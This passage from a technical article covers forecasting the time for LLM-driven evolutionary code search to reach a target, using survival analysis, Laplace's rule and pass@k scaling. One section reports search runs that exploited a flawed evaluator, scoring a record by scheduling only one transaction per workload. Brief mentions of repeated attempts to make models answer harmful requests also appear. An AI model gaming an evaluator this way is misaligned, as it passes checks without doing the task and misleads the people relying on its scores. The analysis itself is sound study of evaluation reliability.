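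Nobody can observe the ceilings directly, but Ellis and Castro suggest inferring them by comparing search methods. If several methods reach the same score with one model, the model is probably what limits the score. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, finished near 44 on the packing problem with all three methods. The inference is weaker if the methods share a flaw, such as discarding ideas that score badly at first. Ellis and Castro describe a system called Engram that avoids this flaw by passing written notes from one agent to the next. In one of its searches, the cost of a solution rose from $772 to $1,104 before falling to $644.

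### The knapsack problem

Ellis and Castro's knapsack problem shows most clearly how much the generator can change the time to target. The task is to choose quantities of 12 types of item to maximize their total value within limits on mass and volume. Most combinations of model and search method could reach the best possible score, but they needed very different numbers of iterations.

| Generator | Median iterations to the optimum, from the fastest to the slowest search method |
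|---|---|
| eb1 family (four closed systems) | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2–24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12–39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17–22 |

The fastest search method depended on the model. Switching from the simplest method to AdaEvolve cut Claude Opus 4.6's median from 39 iterations to 12 but raised GPT-5.4's from 2 to 24. An operator who chose AdaEvolve based on the Claude Opus 4.6 results would have made GPT-5.4 much slower.

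These medians leave out every run that missed the optimum within the budget of 60 iterations, so they understate the time to target. With one search method, no more than 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs reached the optimum, so the median over all its runs with that method is above 60 iterations. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, failed in all 16 runs. Ellis and Castro classify it as generator-limited, but 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17% per run.

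The eb1 systems also do an unknown amount of extra work in each iteration. They combine several models with internal checks, and their developers have not released them publicly. If each call tried 39 programs internally, eb1 would need as many attempts as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the simplest method.

Differences in cost per iteration are common in ordinary searches as well. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that operators pay for. With GPT-5-mini, one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and the search method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range on three of the tasks was 17,000 to 65,000. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents run their own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring.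 This method needed far fewer scored programs than the comparison methods to reach the same quality but cost about the same, so a forecast in iterations would have shown a large speed-up and a forecast in dollars almost none.

### Predicting which model will search well

A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it searches. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest coding models when Ellis and Castro collected their results, yet it was the slowest single model on the knapsack problem. On the packing problem, its median score with the simplest method was 21.5, compared with 45.0 for the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. EvoX raised Claude's score by 46 points, which put it ahead of GPT-OSS-20B.

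*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models on eight tasks, giving every model the same starting population for each task. Models that did better without search usually also did better after 30 rounds of it, but some with nearly equal initial ability had very different final scores. How often a run improved its best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as initial ability did. That measure is of limited use for forecasting, because the improvements come from the same runs whose final scores they explain.

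The same team ran a more convincing experiment. They used two models with similar initial ability to write proposals, one that seldom improved on its parent programs and one that did so more often. As the first model's share of the proposals grew, results became steadily worse on two of the three tasks tested. A forecaster could therefore learn something from a short test of how often a new model improves the programs it receives. However, the 15 models are now old, and the main study had only two runs for each model and task.

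Two models can improve programs equally often and still differ in how large their improvements are or how far they can eventually go. In *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolved programs for analysing cosmological data, 27.9% of the changes proposed by frontier models were improvements, compared with 26.3% for lightweight models. This is one improvement per 3.6 and 3.8 proposals, respectively. But the best program in each of the four applications came from a frontier model, and from a different one each time.

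### The palindrome problem

In another of Ellis and Castro's problems, the scores could not guide the search because every candidate program scored zero. The task was to find a short sequence of moves that visits every open cell of a grid and reads the same forwards and backwards. They tried 22 combinations of generator and search method in 286 runs, which produced over 120,000 candidate programs.

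The programs were serious attempts, with a median length of 220 lines, and 93% used standard pathfinding methods. But the evaluator gave no partial credit, so a path that covered 90% of the cells scored the same as one that covered none. Under the scoring formula, even a valid path would score zero if it were at least twice as long as the reference path. The search was on a plateau like the one in the password landscape, so no search method could identify which programs were getting closer to a solution.

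If every candidate had the same independent chance of success, 120,000 failures would mean that chance is probably no higher than about 1 in 40,000. But it could still be 1 in 100,000, 1 in a trillion or zero, so these results can't support any particular finite estimate of the remaining time.

Partial credit could greatly reduce the number of proposals a search needs. Suppose a valid program has to get six things right, and a proposal has an independent 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. If only a complete solution scores, the search needs a million proposals on average. If the evaluator gives a point for each thing and the search gains the points one at a time without losing any, it needs about 60. Ellis and Castro recommend points for the share of cells covered, but they did not test this. Such points might mislead the search, because a path that covers most of the grid may be impossible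 to turn into a palindrome.

One database project improved its evaluator during the search. The original scoring had trapped the search in false optima, and better scoring helped cut response times by a factor of up to 6.8. An evaluator can also reward programs that skip most of the task, which makes estimates from pilot runs unreliable.

### Simple sampling and elaborate evolution

The choice of search method makes little difference on some problems, though researchers put much of their effort into it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods, with a budget of $20 each, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, which ran for 500 to 800 generations on each problem. The second repeatedly sent a model the same prompt and kept the best program. The third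 worked in rounds and added to each prompt three working programs from the previous round, chosen at random regardless of score.

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. Both counts include two ties. The experiment had only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run could have reversed some of these results. On the problem of arranging spheres in 11 dimensions, the three methods found 402, 438 and 438 spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593.

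The token study by Oved and colleagues is a larger test, with 40 runs for each of 15 combinations of task and evolutionary method. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample, because the prompt also contained earlier programs. When evolution and fresh sampling had the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less on 12 combinations. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on one geometry problem where editing a good program kept improving the result. These leads probably understate evolution's advantage, because it was still improving at the largest budget compared.

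The value of evolution also depends on the model. On a task of planning data transfers, evolution had almost no lead with GPT-5-mini but led by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the network-controller experiment, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found that evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. They matched the number of proposals rather than the cost, which probably favoured evolution.

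Forecasting is easier when sampling does about as well as evolution, because the constant-chance formulas apply exactly to fresh samples from a fixed prompt.

### Restating the problem

On one of the nine problems, a better formulation improved the result more than any change of method did. The problem, known as the uncertainty inequality, is to find a function that makes a bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve's formulation built each function from four terms, and every method reached the same bound of 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. Every method then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

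The original search would probably never have reached a target of 0.350, since all the methods had stopped at the same value. After the change, reaching that target cost at most $20. A forecast based only on the original runs could have been right about that search but wrong about when someone would reach the target.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the reverse by restricting three other problems. One was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. When no radius could exceed 0.1, all three methods reached 2.514, while the best unrestricted result is about 2.636. The other two restrictions similarly lowered performance. This is good evidence that a formulation can limit the best achievable result, but one improved formulation is little evidence of how often such improvements are available.

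The prompt can also change how quickly a search finds a solution that was available all along. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt includes the best known result and advice such as placing larger circles near the centre. With that prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached the known result in 3 of 3 runs. With a prompt that contained minimal expert knowledge, it did so in 1 of 3. This difference is suggestive at best, because if the prompt made no difference, four successes among six runs would include all three runs with the standard prompt one time in five.

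The same expert prompt made the simpler methods slightly worse. The score for repeated sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the score for the method with rounds fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's author wrote it to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. An estimate of how much time a prompt saves therefore applies to one combination of model and search method, and the same prompt may add time with another.

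### Changes during the forecast period

The model or problem statement will often change during a forecast that covers months. Suppose a search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per iteration, and an upgrade after iteration 500 would raise this to 1 in 100. The table compares three forecasts made at the start.

| Forecast | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 693 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
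| 50% chance of the upgrade | 538 | 727 | 2,302 |
| Certain upgrade | 520 | 454 | 749 |

A 50% chance of the upgrade lowers the median development time almost as much as a guaranteed upgrade does. But the 95th percentile remains high, because it depends on how long development takes without the upgrade. A forecaster who assumes that models will improve may get the median about right and still allow far too little time.

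The upgrade might also disappoint, as the knapsack results suggest, so the operator should test the new model before switching. Splitting the iterations equally between the old and new models limits the risk. If the new model is useless, the remaining wait doubles. If it has ten times the old model's chance of success per iteration, the search still runs about 5.5 times as fast as before.

With an evaluator like the one in the palindrome problem, a forecaster cannot complete even the first row of the table, because they have no grounds for choosing a chance of success above zero. A better model may not help, since all ten generators that Ellis and Castro tried on that problem scored zero. The forecaster could still estimate when someone will improve the scoring and how long the search might take after that. A forecast for the current search has to include a substantial probability that it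 never finishes.

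## Forecasting from a batch of pilot runs

When some runs have already reached the target, a forecaster can estimate the time to target from data. The standard tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to study, for example, how long patients live after a treatment. These tools correctly account for runs that stopped before reaching the target.

### A procedure

1. Fix the target score, the number of runs and the length of each run before looking at any results. A forecaster who sets the target afterwards, at the best score in the batch, guarantees at least one success however poor the search is.
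2. Start every run separately, with the same starting program, model, prompt and evaluator. Runs that share an archive are not independent, and an operator who improves the prompt after watching the early runs is no longer repeating the same search.
3. For each run, record the iteration at which it first reached the target. If it never did, record its length and mark it as censored.
4. Estimate the survival curve, which gives the share of runs that have not yet succeeded after each number of iterations.
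5. Fit several models of the hazard, because the survival curve ends where the pilot runs end.
6. Test the models on runs, or on later parts of runs, that played no role in fitting them.
7. Report the median, some upper percentiles and the chance of success within the budget, separately for each model that the data cannot rule out.

### Twenty runs with three successes

Suppose an operator makes 20 runs of 200 iterations each, and three of them reach the target, at iterations 60, 110 and 170. The average of those three times is 113 iterations, which is too low because it ignores the 17 runs that failed. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) describes another common shortcut, which treats a run that hit its time limit as if it had succeeded at that moment. This gives an average of 187, which is still too low because each unfinished run would have needed more than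 200 iterations.

The usual estimate of the survival curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, is

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all success times *t*ᵢ up to *t*,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of runs still going just before *t*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ is the number that succeed at *t*ᵢ. The three successes contribute 19/20, 18/19 and 17/18, so the curve drops to 0.95, then 0.90, then 0.85. If another run had crashed at iteration 100, it would count among the runs still going at 60 but not at 110. The estimate would therefore use exactly what that run showed. The curve ends at iteration 200 with 85% of runs unfinished, so it cannot give a median.

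To forecast beyond iteration 200, the forecaster has to assume something about the hazard. If it is constant, the best estimate is the number of successes divided by all the iterations spent:

3/(60 + 110 + 170 + 17 × 200) = 3/3,740,

or about 1 in 1,247. One run then has a 55% chance of succeeding within 1,000 iterations, with a median time of 864 iterations and a 95th percentile of about 3,730.

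Three successes are weak evidence, even if the hazard is constant. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard runs from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 430, so the chance of success within 1,000 iterations could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. The gamma formula from the discussion of heavy tails can build this uncertainty into the forecast. If the forecaster starts by giving equal weight to every tenfold range of hazards, the pilot data give *a* = 3 and *b* = 3,740. The median rises only to 972 iterations, but the 95th percentile rises to about 6,400. More successes would narrow the interval. With 30, the upper end would be only about twice the lower end, but getting that many at this rate would take about 200 runs.

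The hazard may also not be constant. Perhaps only 20% of runs can ever succeed, because the others end up in a bad basin. If the runs that can succeed have a hazard of 1 in 144, then 15% of all runs succeed by iteration 200, as in the pilot. Or the hazard may rise during a run because the search has to make preliminary progress before it can succeed. In the best-fitting Weibull model, a common type, the hazard grows as *t*^0.6. The last column of the table shows how probable the pilot results are under each model, relative to the constant-hazard model.

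| Model | One new run of 1,000 iterations | An unfinished run, continued for 1,000 more | Five new runs of 200 | Relative probability of the pilot results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1 |
| Only 20% of runs can succeed | 20% | 6% | 56% | 0.6 |
| Rising hazard | 88% | 93% | 56% | 1.3 |

The pilot data barely distinguish between these models, although their forecasts for continuing an unfinished run range from 6% to 93%. The models all give five new runs of 200 iterations a 56% chance of at least one success, because the pilot measured runs of that length directly. Five short runs are therefore the safer choice for an operator who can run 1,000 more iterations. The 56% is still uncertain, because three successes in 20 runs are consistent with a success rate between 3% and 38% per run. Across that range, the chance that at least one of five new runs succeeds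 goes from 15% to 91%.

Repeating the pilot would hardly help to choose between the models, since all three predict about three successes in the next 20 runs. Continuing the 17 unfinished runs to iteration 1,000 would help much more. The constant-hazard model predicts about 8 further successes in those runs, the 20% model about 1 and the rising-hazard model about 15. Continuing them would take at most 13,600 iterations.

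With so few successes, a test on held-out data can catch only large errors. For example, the forecaster could fit a constant hazard to the first 100 iterations of every run and use it to predict the next 100. Those first iterations contain one success in 1,960, so the model predicts about one success in the next 100 iterations of each run combined, and there were two. If the model were right, two or more successes would occur about one time in four, so it passes the test, but the other two models would probably pass too.

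### More runs or longer runs

An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues measured this trade-off by reusing the logs of finished runs. They had 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of search method and task. To see what *k* runs of length *t* would have achieved, they cut every log at iteration *t* and averaged the best score over all possible sets of *k* runs. If the 40 runs are ranked by score, from *M*₁ (lowest) to *M*₄₀ (highest), this average is

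the sum over *j* of *M*ⱼ × C(*j* − 1, *k* − 1)/C(40, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the run ranked *j* is the best in a random set of *k*.

The experiment ran three search methods (EvoX, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) on five tasks, for 120,000 proposals, all with GPT-5-mini. For the three computer-systems tasks, the table shows the best way to split a tenth of the full budget, or about 800 proposals, into runs. Each split is written as the number of runs times the length of each run.

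| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling language-model servers | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Planning data transfers | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

No single rule fits these results. With the full budget of 8,000 proposals, the best length ranged from 40 to 171 iterations, so no combination on these tasks needed all 200. But the choice of split can make little difference to the score. On the server task, a single full-length EvoX run scored 26.254 on average and the best of 40 scored 26.256, so extra full-length runs gained almost nothing. An operator should check how much score a different split would lose before reorganising a search around the best one.

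The best method also changed with the number of runs. On the data-transfer task, where Oved and colleagues give scores in thousandths, EvoX runs averaged 1.19, compared with 1.33 for OpenEvolve and 1.50 for AdaEvolve. The best of 40 runs scored 1.82 for EvoX, 1.52 for OpenEvolve and 1.59 for AdaEvolve. EvoX was therefore the only method to reach a target of 1.7, but a forecaster who compared the averages of a few pilot runs would have chosen AdaEvolve.

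EvoX also overtook AdaEvolve on one of the two mathematical tasks, placing points in a triangle to make the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. On the other, a circle-packing problem, the two were nearly tied, both with one run and with 40.

The best result from 40 runs depends heavily on one or two lucky runs. If only one of the 40 EvoX runs passed 1.7, the true success rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 13%. To see how stable the rankings were, Oved and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples from their runs and checked how often a smaller budget gave a different ranking from the full budget. On every task, the ranking became reliable only after a large part of the budget had been used. They leave open how to predict the best split without first doing all the runs.

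For a fixed target, the restart formula given earlier gives a rough answer. In the 20-run example, stopping every run at iteration 110 would have used 2,150 iterations for two successes, or 1,075 per success. Stopping at 170 would have used 1,077 per success, and stopping at 200 would have used 1,247. With only three successes, these differences are far too small to trust, and a limit set exactly at the time of a success will look better than it is.

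### A record score from a flawed evaluator

In the transaction task, a program had to order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they would finish as early as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, but it scheduled only one transaction from each workload. The evaluator missed this because it checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

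Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited this flaw. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, left out about 45 of the 300 transactions. Only EvoX's best program, which scored 4,386, scheduled all 300.

A time to target measured with this evaluator can be wrong. Nothing in the data suggests that a program that schedules every transaction could score 10,000, yet the logs would show two successes in 40 runs at that target, and a forecaster would give ten more runs a 40% chance of at least one more. The flaw probably distorted the averages too. AdaEvolve had the highest average score, at 4,766, but if both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is below the averages of the other two methods.

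Oved and colleagues kept the official scores so that others could compare them with earlier work. They argue that doing many runs helps expose such flaws. A set of three AdaEvolve runs would have included one of the two exploits only about 15% of the time, and someone would still have had to read the winning program to notice it.

Rescoring the logged programs with a corrected evaluator only partly fixes the problem. Once a run finds an exploit, later programs build on it, so the later iterations show little about how long the search would take without the exploit. One option is to treat the run as censored at the iteration where the exploit first appeared. This assumes that runs that find exploits are otherwise as close to a real solution as runs that don't, which may be wrong.

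### Repeated attempts at many problems

Some forecasts cover a set of problems, such as what share of 100 tasks a model will solve with 1,000 attempts at each. If each attempt at problem *i* succeeds independently with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. But earlier experiments found that the average failure rate over a set of problems often falls much more slowly, as a power of *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens because the problems differ in difficulty.

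Suppose the chances *p*ᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is

∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1),

or about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. By contrast, a single problem with a chance of one half already has a failure rate of 0.1% after 10 attempts. In the mixed set, attempts quickly solve the easy problems, and after 100 attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with a chance of a few percent or less.

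Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of the chances near zero is close to *C* × *p*^(*b*−1), then for large *k* the average success rate satisfies

−log(success rate) ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*).

When failures are rare, the left side is almost the same as the failure rate. A small *b* means many very hard problems. Making ten times as many attempts cuts failures to a tenth when *b* = 1, but only halves them when *b* = 0.3. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this pattern of very hard problems.

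Their data fit this explanation. The data came from models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to make other models answer 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts. The average failure rates followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. It answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

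A forecaster can therefore estimate the distribution of difficulties and calculate the average from it, instead of drawing a line through the averages. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known exponent *b*, it reduced the error in their estimate of *b* by about a factor of ten.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several reasons why drawing a line through the averages goes wrong. The averages for different *k* come from the same attempts, so they are not separate pieces of evidence, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a different power law from the later part. For example, suppose the failure rate is

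1/*k* + 0.01/*k*^0.2.

The first term accounts for nearly all of the failure rate up to *k* = 10. A forecaster who extrapolates that term to 10,000 attempts would predict a failure rate of 0.01%, but the true rate is 0.17%.

No extrapolation is necessary while *k* is at most the number of attempts already made. With *s* successes in *n* attempts, an unbiased estimate of the chance that *k* attempts include a success is

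1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

If each run in the 20-run example counts as one attempt, this gives 60% for five new runs. The earlier figure of 56%, from 1 − 0.85^5, comes from a formula whose estimates are slightly too low on average.

For larger *k*, Kazdan and colleagues assume that the problems' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. They choose the beta distribution that makes the observed numbers of successes most probable. Ten failed attempts at a problem are then evidence that its chance of success is low, but not necessarily zero. Their method also directs attempts to where they are most informative, by always choosing a problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the fewest attempts.

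They tested this on problems in mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem. They fitted the model to a small part of the data and compared its predictions with the full record. Its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, including the one from Schaeffer and colleagues, which predicted too few successes for large *k*. Straight-line fits sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure chances below about 1 in 10,000, which matter most for forecasts over millions of attempts.

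These formulas require each attempt to have the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that repair code using feedback or adapt to earlier failures. The iterations of an evolutionary run therefore can't count as attempts, because their prompts depend on what the run has already produced. Whole runs can count as attempts if they start separately and nobody changes the setup between them.

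Even with independent runs, uncertainty about their shared success rate matters more as *k* grows. In the 20-run example, a success rate of exactly 15% would give 50 new runs a 0.03% chance of all failing. If the forecaster instead considers every success rate equally likely before the pilot, the chance is 0.6%, about 20 times as high. It is higher for the same reason as with mixed problems. Most of that 0.6% comes from the possibility that the true rate is well below 15%.

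### Fitting curves to scores

Forecasting when a run will reach its target by fitting a curve to its best score so far can be unreliable, because curves that fit the same scores can give very different forecasts. Suppose a run scores 40 at iteration 10 and 50 at iteration 100. The curve 30 + 10 log₁₀ *t* passes through both points and reaches 60 at iteration 1,000. The curve 51.1 − 111/*t* also passes through both, to within rounding, but never exceeds 51.1. More points from the same run may not help much, because the best score changes only when the run improves on it, so a thousand iterations with five improvements contain little more than five observations.

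Even a perfect record of the curve leaves out the programs the run holds, which affect what it can do next, as Ellis and Castro's theorem on best scores shows. Averaging many runs gives a smoother curve but doesn't show whether individual runs reach a target, because the average can stay below a target that some of them reach, as in their packing example.

Extrapolation works better for training a single neural network, where the error usually falls smoothly. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) used partial training curves to predict which of several settings would give the lowest final error. In one comparison on a model with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers, this method beat picking the current leader once training was at least 40% complete. Before that, picking the current leader did well.

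Forecasts across many training runs are less dependable. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested ways of projecting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the computing power used to train it. The projections were very sensitive to choices in the analysis, although two standard methods reliably predicted the best model size on the benchmark's standard language-model test. There is even less reason to trust such projections for a search, because the curve of its best result so far has jumps and plateaus that the usual scaling formulas leave out.

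### Estimating the best of many runs

Extreme-value theory describes the highest of many independent draws. Whatever distribution the draws come from, the distribution of the highest value, after suitable rescaling, can approach only three types. A forecaster could use this to estimate the best final score among 1,000 runs from the scores of a few dozen.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the upper tail, which a small batch hardly shows. Suppose final scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the expected best score for three possible shapes.

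| Shape of the distribution | Best of 20 runs | Best of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between two limits | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Bell curve | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| Exponential tail above 45 | 63.0 | 82.4 |

Reaching a target of 70 is impossible under the first shape. Within 1,000 runs, it is very unlikely under the bell curve and almost certain under the exponential tail. With 20 runs, the expected best scores differ by about five points, roughly one standard deviation of a single run's score.

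Rainfall forecasters face a similar problem. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) describes a competition to estimate how often three extreme events occurred in 50 runs of a climate model, given only four of the runs. One event appeared once in those four, and the other two did not appear. To check its model, the paper uses the highest values seen to predict the next highest, while an imaginary opponent bets on whether each prediction will be too high or too low. If the opponent wins a lot of money, the predictions are consistently biased. A forecaster could apply the same test to the scores of pilot runs.

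*A thrust to trust minimum thrust* (2025) tests such estimates on problems where the true maximum is known but the search does not reach it. The same test makes sense for software, for example on packing problems with a proven best solution.

The theory mostly assumes that all draws are independent and come from one distribution. Whole runs may meet these conditions, but a small batch can still miss a rare cluster of high scores, in which case the tail fitted to the lower scores gives no information about the higher ones.

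The highest score may also come from a bad candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It analyzes this method by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. On this view, more samples can make the selected answer less reliable if the scores of incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail. The exploit in the transaction task is an extreme case, because the flawed programs scored far above any program that did the whole job.

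### Predicting from features of the problem or the search

A forecaster with no runs on a new problem could use runs on similar ones. Hutter and colleagues trace this approach to at least the mid-1990s. Researchers run a program on many problems, describe each problem by measurable features such as its size, and fit a regression that predicts the running time. SATzilla, a well-known example, uses such predictions to choose a solver for each logic problem. But Hutter and colleagues cite a comparison in which choosing solvers with a poor regression method gave worse results than always using the single best solver.

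*Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017) predicts the whole distribution of running times, so a forecaster can take whichever percentiles they need. A single expected time would hide the heavy tails that make search times risky.

There is little suitable data for doing this with language-model-driven search. Ellis and Castro covered only three problems, and Oved and colleagues five. Estimating how a feature of the problem affects the time to target requires data from many different problems, and a thousand runs on three problems still provide only three examples. The regression may also need new data whenever the generator changes, because the effective landscape changes with it.

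Features of the search itself are easier to collect. In their study of 15 models on eight tasks, Zhang and colleagues used 72,000 proposals to compare how well several of these features predicted the final score. First-round results predicted it only weakly. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, had the highest average score after the first round but finished fifth, while Mistral-24B-Instruct, a smaller open model, finished first. How much new candidates differed from all earlier ones did not predict the final score.

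The most useful predictor of final scores was how often a model's proposals beat the parent programs in the prompt. A regression on initial ability and the average size of the changes explained about 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding this improvement rate raised that to 37%. Zhang and colleagues measured the rate over whole runs, so a forecaster who has seen only the first few rounds should expect to do worse.

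Zhang and colleagues also modelled the chance that a round would improve on the best score so far. This resembles a hazard model, but the event is any improvement rather than reaching a fixed target. Improvements came mostly in the early rounds. Unusual candidates were associated with more improvements only while the population stayed concentrated around similar solutions.

The improvements could have come early even if the searches weren't running out of possibilities. If every round drew fresh, independent candidates, the chance that round *g* sets a new record would be 1/*g*, because the record gets harder to beat. Over 30 rounds, the first ten would bring about 2.9 improvements on average and the last ten about 0.4, but the chance of reaching any fixed target would be the same in every round. A forecaster who takes slowing improvements to mean that each round's chance of success is falling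 could therefore give up on a search whose chance has not changed.

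## Forecasting a target that no run has reached

Survival analysis needs at least one success before it can produce a forecast. If every run has failed, the survival curve stays at 100%, and the usual estimate of a constant hazard is zero. A hazard of zero would mean that the search will never succeed, which a series of failures can't show.

### What failures rule out

Suppose 1,000 independent attempts have all failed, and each had the same chance *p* of success. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, or 1 in 334. This is the 95% upper bound on *p*, because any larger *p* would make 1,000 failures less than 5% likely. For *n* failures the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule when nobody in a drug trial of more than 30 patients had a particular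 side effect. The 99% bound is roughly 4.6/*n*.

The failures set no lower limit on the chance of success per attempt, because a chance of zero fits them best. The mean wait is therefore probably at least 334 attempts, but it could be a million or infinite. A million failures would raise the minimum to about 334,000 and still leave no maximum. A maximum can only come from a prior, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster assigned before seeing the results.

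Even the upper bound requires independent attempts. If the 1,000 failures were iterations in 20 runs of 50, and each run could get stuck early, the forecaster has only 20 independent failures, and the bound is 14% per run. The evaluator also has to accept correct solutions. If it rejects half of them, the bound on the chance of finding one doubles from 0.3% to 0.6% per independent attempt.

### Laplace's rule

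The oldest way to get a full forecast from failures alone is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. It treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

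After 1,000 failures, the next attempt has a 1 in 1,002 chance of success, and the next 1,000 attempts have a 50% chance of including at least one success. The mean wait is infinite because the forecast has the same kind of tail as the gamma forecast with *a* = 1.

The answer depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no higher cost. He counted each year from 1956, when AI research began, as a failed attempt. With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting every two years as one attempt lowers that figure to 83%, and counting every month as one raises it to 99%.

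Under Laplace's rule, the length of time or number of iterations counted as one attempt hardly matters after many failures. After 1,000 failed iterations, the chance of success in the next 1,000 is about 50%, whether they are counted individually or in blocks of ten. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for when there have been few failures. It adds one imaginary success if there have been no real ones, so the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is *m*/(*n* + *m*), and measuring in months gives the same answer.

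The forecaster still has to choose between counting time and counting work. Suppose a search made 1,000 iterations in ten months and faster hardware will allow another 1,000 next month. Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance of success next month if the forecaster counts months, and 50% if they count iterations. In Davidson's case, counting each year of one researcher's work as an attempt raised the 20% to 71%, because the field was growing fast. Counting years can also overstate past work, because it treats a year in which nobody worked on the problem as a failed attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao warns, in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

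### Starting from a lower chance of success

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. His semi-informative priors let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the chance that the first trial succeeds, 1/*N*;
- the number of virtual successes, *v*, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate;
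- the date from which to count failures;
- what counts as a trial.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. When *v* is 1, there is a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials, so choosing *N* means guessing the median difficulty in advance. After *n* failed trials, the chance of success in the next *m* trials is then *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

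For AGI, with one trial per year, Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300. The 64 failed years lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. With *N* between 100 and 1,000, the estimate ranges from 9% to 1%. Most of the difference from Laplace's 20% therefore comes from what the forecaster believed in 1956. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036.

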